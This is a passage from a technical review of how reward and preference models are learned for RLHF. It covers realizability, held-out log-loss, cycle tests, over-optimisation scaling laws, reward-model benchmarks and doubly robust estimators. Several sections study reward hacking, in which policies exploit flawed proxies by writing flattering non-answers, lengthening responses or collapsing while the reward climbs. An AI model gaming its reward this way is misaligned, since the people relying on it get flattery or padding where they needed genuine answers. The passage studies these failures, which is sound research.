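The bound has the same form as the bounds for rewards, with a coverage coefficient $C$ and the logarithm of the class size. Coverage is harder to achieve here because the data must cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a fixed set of long responses, which is one reason they also study collecting new comparisons during training.

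In the answer-length example, realizability fails if the preference function takes only the lengths of the two responses as input. When 80% of the prompts are factual questions, the fitted function predicts that people prefer long responses 36% of the time. The equilibrium is then always to answer briefly, the same mistake that results from the length-only reward. Munos and colleagues argue that preference functions depend less than rewards on which comparisons the data contain, but they note that this holds exactly only with "perfect representations" and unlimited data.

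Learning a preference function also means estimating more numbers. For 100 possible responses to a prompt, a reward function needs 99 numbers once its level is fixed, while an unrestricted preference function needs 4,950, one for each pair of responses. If each number can take equally many values, the logarithm of the class size is 50 times as large, and the same guarantee requires about 50 times as many comparisons.

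Other guarantees rely on different assumptions. Munos and colleagues, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, treat the preference model as known, so their convergence theorem covers finding the equilibrium but not learning people's preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes a finite class of policies and measures regret against the best policy in that class.

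In practice, preference models can be more accurate than reward models. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama 3 8B on the same data. On reasoning questions, the preference model chose the better response 94.8% of the time and the Bradley–Terry reward model 87.8%. On chat and safety, the two were within two percentage points of each other. The gap on reasoning doesn't show that preferences form cycles, because reasoning questions usually have a correct answer and seeing two solutions side by side may make mistakes easier to spot. Munos and colleagues ran a summarisation experiment in which a language model judge preferred the best Nash policy to the RLHF policy 60% of the time, but they caution that the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches.

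Like the Borda count, win rates don't measure how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, the Nash policy never mentions the grant, because leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons.

### A scalar reward as a summary

A scalar reward can be useful even when it doesn't explain every choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on how people's deviations from the average benefit are distributed, the fitted reward ranks responses by average benefit if those deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible when annotators differ mainly through random errors, but it fails when some responses divide people more than others, as the answer about the Pell Grant does.

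Whether a cycle does any harm depends on the goal. If each reader in the example gets 2 points from their favourite answer, 1 from the second and 0 from the last, all three answers are worth 1 on average, so the constant reward is exactly right and every answer is equally good. If the goal is a high win rate, a policy that always writes the short answer does badly against the long one, which two thirds of readers prefer.

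Ye and colleagues take the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry models as a sign that human preferences are too complicated for these models to capture. This is weak evidence, since even the true reward predicts only 73% of choices in the answer-length example.

The stronger objection is that a regret bound limits how much a policy loses under the true reward, so it has no clear meaning if there isn't one. The best-fitting reward can't replace the true reward, because it depends on which responses people compared. An analyst therefore has to choose another standard, such as average benefit or win rate, and show that the fitted reward leads to policies that do well by it. If the data record who made each comparison, the analyst can fit a separate reward for each group of people, and each group may then have a true reward, but someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets.

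## What data can reveal about the assumption

Data can show that a class does not contain the true reward, and can sometimes put an upper bound on the class's error for responses like those people have compared. No data set can prove that the true reward is in the class, because changing the reward of a response that nobody has compared leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged.

### Held-out likelihood and label noise

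The simplest check is to fit a reward on some of the comparisons and calculate its log-loss, the average negative log-likelihood, on the rest. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the identity behind this check, which for comparisons reads

$$\text{expected log-loss}=\text{entropy of the labels}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_r)\big].$$

The entropy comes from noise in people's choices, and no reward function can remove it. In the answer-length example with balanced data, the length-only class has a loss of 0.693 and the true reward has a loss of 0.582. An analyst who sees only 0.693 can't tell whether the class is too small or people choose at random.

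Comparing two models is more informative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested two choice models on 1,812 human preferences between short stretches of behaviour. The usual model, based on the sum of rewards in each stretch, had a loss of 0.62. A model based on how far each stretch falls short of optimal behaviour had a loss of 0.57. The second model predicts these people's preferences better, but it may also be wrong, since nobody knows the entropy of their labels.

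Repeated labels can get around the unknown entropy. Suppose two people independently judge the same pair, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 otherwise. If the fitted reward predicts a probability $\hat p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-z_1)(\hat p-z_2)\big]=(\hat p-p^*)^2,$$

so the average of this product over many pairs estimates the squared error directly. The estimate is noisy, however. When choices are close to even, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.0025, and a typical error in choice probability of less than about 0.07 would go unnoticed. Detecting an error of 0.01 would take about 25 million pairs.

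### Calibration and larger classes

A reward is calibrated if people prefer a response 70% of the time when the reward predicts 70%, and likewise for every other prediction. The length-only class passes this test even though it lacks the true reward. When 80% of prompts are factual questions, it predicts that long responses win 36% of the time, and they do. The analyst would have to separate the two kinds of prompt to find that long responses win 27% of comparisons on factual questions and 73% on essay requests. Checking calibration within groups therefore reveals errors only in the groups that the analyst thought to check.

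Refitting with a larger class relies less on the analyst's guesses. Adding the interaction term here reduces the expected log-loss by 0.072 per comparison. The total improvement over 1,000 held-out comparisons is about 72, with a standard error of 12, so the analyst would almost certainly notice it.

If a larger class does not improve on the smaller one, that is weaker evidence for the assumption than an improvement would be against it. Both classes may lack the same feature, for instance because they use the same embedding. There may also be too few comparisons to fit the larger class, or training may not find the best function in it, as can happen when decision trees are grown greedily.

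### Tests for cycles

In the earlier cycle of three responses, the log-odds sum to 2.08 instead of the zero that the Bradley–Terry model requires. With 30 comparisons of each pair, the sum's standard error is about 0.67, so an analyst could detect the cycle. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a general test based on the distance between the observed win rates and the closest Bradley–Terry model. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) does the same for models with other noise distributions. Both papers study the critical threshold, roughly the smallest deviation that a test can reliably detect with the available data.

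These tests check whether any reward function explains the choices. The choices in the answer-length example would pass, even though the length-only class doesn't contain the reward function that explains them. The tests also need comparisons that form loops, because if each response appears in only one comparison, as is usual in preference data for language models, some Bradley–Terry model fits any set of win rates exactly. A test also can't determine whether pairs that nobody compared would fit the model, as the 2025 paper points out.

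### Accurate rewards and poor policies

A fitted reward that is accurate on almost all test pairs can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a flattering non-answer 0.1% of the time. Non-answers have a true reward of 0, and all other responses have a true reward of 1. The fitted reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to non-answers. If test pairs are sampled from the reference policy, the fitted reward gap is exactly right for 99.8% of them. But a policy that maximises the fitted reward writes only non-answers. Even with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, at $\beta=0.5$, 75% of responses are non-answers, and the average true reward falls from 0.999 to 0.25. This can happen even if the class contains the true reward, because the data may include too few non-answers to correct the mistake.

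Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe a different problem. Accuracy measures only how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly, but training also depends on how far apart their scores are. They prove that the time policy-gradient training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\big(\text{average variance of the fitted reward}\big)^{-1/3},$$

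where the variance is over the initial policy's responses to each prompt. Dividing every reward by 1,000 leaves the accuracy at 100% but reduces the variance by a factor of a million, so the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of 100. For policies that store a separate number for each response, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to train against than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

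Held-out likelihood would detect the division by 1,000, because the shrunken reward predicts nearly even odds for every pair. It would not detect a true reward that varies little among the responses a particular policy produces. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward. Regret bounds leave out this difficulty when they assume the policy step finds the exact maximum.

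*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to individual errors. A low score for a mediocre response can help when the initial policy writes that response more often than the best one, because training can otherwise stall on it. An error on a response that the initial policy almost never writes has little effect at first. This is consistent with the example of the non-answers, which concerns the fully optimised policy. The largest initial probability that the paper's bound allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so the bound offers little protection in long runs. Shang and colleagues also adjusted ranking accuracy to weight errors by their likely harm. The adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

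### Over-optimisation when the truth is another model

To measure how a policy does under the true reward, researchers need to know that reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they held out 10%. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised against the proxies. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the response with the highest proxy score from $n$ attempts, the gold reward followed

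$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gold reward rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even as the proxy score continues to rise. This decline is called over-optimisation. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold rewards, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance.

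Neither result isolates approximation error. A larger pre-trained network can represent more functions, but it may also learn more from the same comparisons. All the proxies were smaller than the gold model, and nobody knows whether any of them could represent it. A proxy with the gold model's architecture would have satisfied realizability for the reward, so any remaining loss would have come from the data or from training. Another complication is that the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, which no finite rewards can guarantee under the Bradley–Terry model. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxies afterwards. They found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

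Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked more closely at the amount of data. In their theory, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, a divergence of at most $K$ from the initial policy, and a share $p$ of all responses suitable for each prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

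$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the largest of $m$ independent normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. If $p=1$ and $K$ is large, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the peak gold reward with an $R^2$ of 0.992. A line in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, while lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted much worse.

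In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the responses in it. This corresponds to a table of rewards, which has no approximation error, so all the loss comes from limited data. But the networks improved on 128 prompts that were not in their training data. The close fit therefore doesn't show that the networks have no approximation error. Such an error would eventually flatten the curve, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ already grows so slowly that a plateau would be hard to recognise. Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the amount of data and its coverage rose together.

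### Reward-model size and benchmark accuracy

Varying both model size and data gives a better chance of separating the causes. If a small model stops improving as data accumulate while a larger one continues, the small model's class or training is probably the limit. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With more data, the larger models' loss fell on more of the benchmarks that have objectively correct answers, while the smaller models improved little or not at all. This is the clearest sign of approximation error in these studies, but it isn't conclusive. The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, so slow progress can end without a change of model class.

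On tests of subjective preference, scores showed no clear trend with model size or amount of data. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while their larger models were more neutral about style. If so, the people behind the training data differ in their preferences from those behind the tests, and a richer model class cannot remove that difference.

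Other results do not clearly separate the effects of the model class from those of the data. An early fit in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) implied that doubling the data would add about twice as much accuracy as doubling the number of parameters, but a second data set behaved quite differently. *SoliReward* (2025) reports that reward models for generated video improved greatly from 1 to 8 billion parameters and only slightly from 8 to 14 billion. It attributes the large improvement to the smallest model's limited capacity and the slight one to limited data. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require more data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion on five of seven benchmarks, which the paper credits to the quality of its training data. A small model's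 poor score therefore does not prove that its class is too small.

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model picks among responses better than it predicts how well the model trains a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark and used each to pick the best of 16 responses. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on this task. They then trained policies with 17 of the models using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same line of base models and used similar prompts. Otherwise performance dropped substantially, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. The effect of the prompts suggests a coverage problem, while the effect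 of the base model may come from errors inherited from pre-training.

Other studies found larger discrepancies. *R-Align* (2026) used two language models with similar benchmark scores as judges to train copies of the same policy. One copy improved steadily, while the other's performance collapsed even as its reward rose. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making responses longer. Response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have been unable to represent what makes an answer good, but the two models also differed in what they had learned in pre-training.

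*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of human-written stories. But in seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the same gold model. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

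Poor coverage could explain this, since the policies' stories were unlike the human ones. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a direct judge began with the same line. But the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and the gold model was a direct judge from the same family. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the stories, and it chose those from the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to settle the question.

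### Choosing a class from the data

Luo and colleagues assume that the true function is smooth, rather than that the model class contains it exactly, and let the class grow with the amount of data. In practice, an analyst can choose the size of the class by fitting several classes and keeping the one with the lowest held-out loss.

This choice has a guarantee of its own. If all fitted reward gaps lie between $-1$ and $1$, the log-loss on a single comparison varies by at most 1. With $k$ fitted candidates and $m$ held-out comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen candidate's expected loss exceeds the lowest among the candidates by at most

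$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For 20 candidates, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.037. That is small enough to guarantee choosing the class with the interaction term over the length-only class, since the two differ by 0.072.

None of the candidate classes has to contain the true reward, but the guarantee concerns only the best candidate, and only pairs like those held out. The procedure also selects for low error at the current amount of data. In the earlier example with 50 and 5,000 weights, it would pick the smaller class at 33,000 comparisons, although only the larger one contains the truth. Choosing a class for Q-functions requires an indirect method, such as the tournament described earlier, because there are no held-out Q-values to predict.

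### Combining two models so that one may be wrong

Doubly robust estimators combine two models and give the right answer with unlimited data if either is correct. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to reward learning in a method called variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). Besides the reward model $r_\theta$, they fit a more flexible auxiliary model that predicts which response people prefer and need not be based on rewards. Let $\ell_\theta$ be the reward model's loss on a recorded choice, and $\bar\ell_\theta$ its expected loss on a pair if people chose as the auxiliary model predicts. VRPO minimises

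$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i \ell_\theta(i)}_{\text{ordinary loss}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\bar\ell_\theta(i)}_{\text{same pairs, predicted choices}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell_\theta\big]}_{\text{fresh pairs, predicted choices}}.$$

If the analyst knows the reference policy that generated the data, the last two terms cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is wrong. If the auxiliary model is right instead, the first two terms cancel on average, and the last term fits the reward model to the true preferences on fresh pairs.

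The double robustness holds only if the reward class contains the true reward. Otherwise, with a known reference policy, VRPO converges to the same best-fitting reward as ordinary maximum likelihood. With the length-only class and 80% factual prompts, the weight on length still tends to $-0.57$ and the regret to 0.2. VRPO does reduce the variance. When the class is too small, the best fit depends on which pairs are in the sample, and VRPO averages out this variation by using predicted choices on fresh pairs. The variance guarantee also requires the auxiliary model's largest error to shrink to zero as data accumulate, so the auxiliary class must still be rich. On a data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, VRPO's responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons against the baseline methods' responses.

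Another approach is to estimate a quantity that makes sense whether or not a reward function explains the choices. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do this for rankings of language models. They score each model by averaging a chosen function of the preference probabilities over prompts; the average win rate is one such score. Any machine learning method can estimate the probabilities (their experiments use boosted trees). They then correct the estimated score using the differences between recorded and predicted choices, giving more weight to pairs that were less likely to receive a label.

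Suppose one model always writes long answers and another always writes short ones, and the long answers win 36% of comparisons. If a poor predictor gives the long answer a 50% chance of winning every comparison, its predictions are 14 points too high on average, and subtracting this average gap corrects the estimate to 36%. In simulations with 1,000 samples, nominal 95% confidence intervals for win rates contained the true value 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it. For scores that are not simple averages of the probabilities, such as Bradley–Terry scores, the correction removes only the leading part of the error, so the predictions must still be reasonably accurate.

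The method assumes that every relevant pair has some chance of receiving a label and that, for a given prompt, this chance doesn't depend on the preference. Frauen and colleagues found that assuming the Bradley–Terry model made estimates more precise when the model was true and worse when it wasn't. Evaluating two fixed models is easier than learning a policy, and even a correct win rate of 36% doesn't show which prompts need long answers.

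Chernozhukov, Newey and Semenova (2019), in *Welfare Analysis in Dynamic Models*, obtain a similar result for people who plan ahead. They estimate weighted averages of the value function, $\mathbb{E}[w(s)V(s)]$, where the weights $w$ might pick out one group of people. Let $\bar r(s)$ be the expected reward per step in state $s$, including the private shocks. Their approach adds a second function $\alpha$, which tracks how earlier states contribute to the average, and which satisfies

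$$\alpha(s')=w(s')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(s)\mid s'\big].$$

The expectation runs backwards, from a state to the one before it. With estimates $\hat V$ and $\hat\alpha$, the average

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(s)\hat V(s)+\hat\alpha(s)\big(\bar r(s)+\gamma\hat V(s')-\hat V(s)\big)\Big]$$

is correct if either estimate is. When $\hat V$ is right, the term in brackets averages to zero in every state. When $\hat\alpha$ is right, all the terms with $\hat V$ cancel. The analyst can estimate either function with neural networks or random forests.

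The plain average, with $w=1$, doesn't require a value function. If the distribution of states stays the same over time, the average value equals the average reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, an average reward of 0.3 gives an average value of 6. Zhan, Huang and colleagues used a similar pair of functions to find a good policy, but needed both classes to contain the truth. Chernozhukov and colleagues need only one correct function because they evaluate existing behaviour instead of searching for a better policy. They still assume a stable distribution of states, a known discount factor and a reward that the data identify, so an error in the assumed reward would carry over into the estimated welfare.
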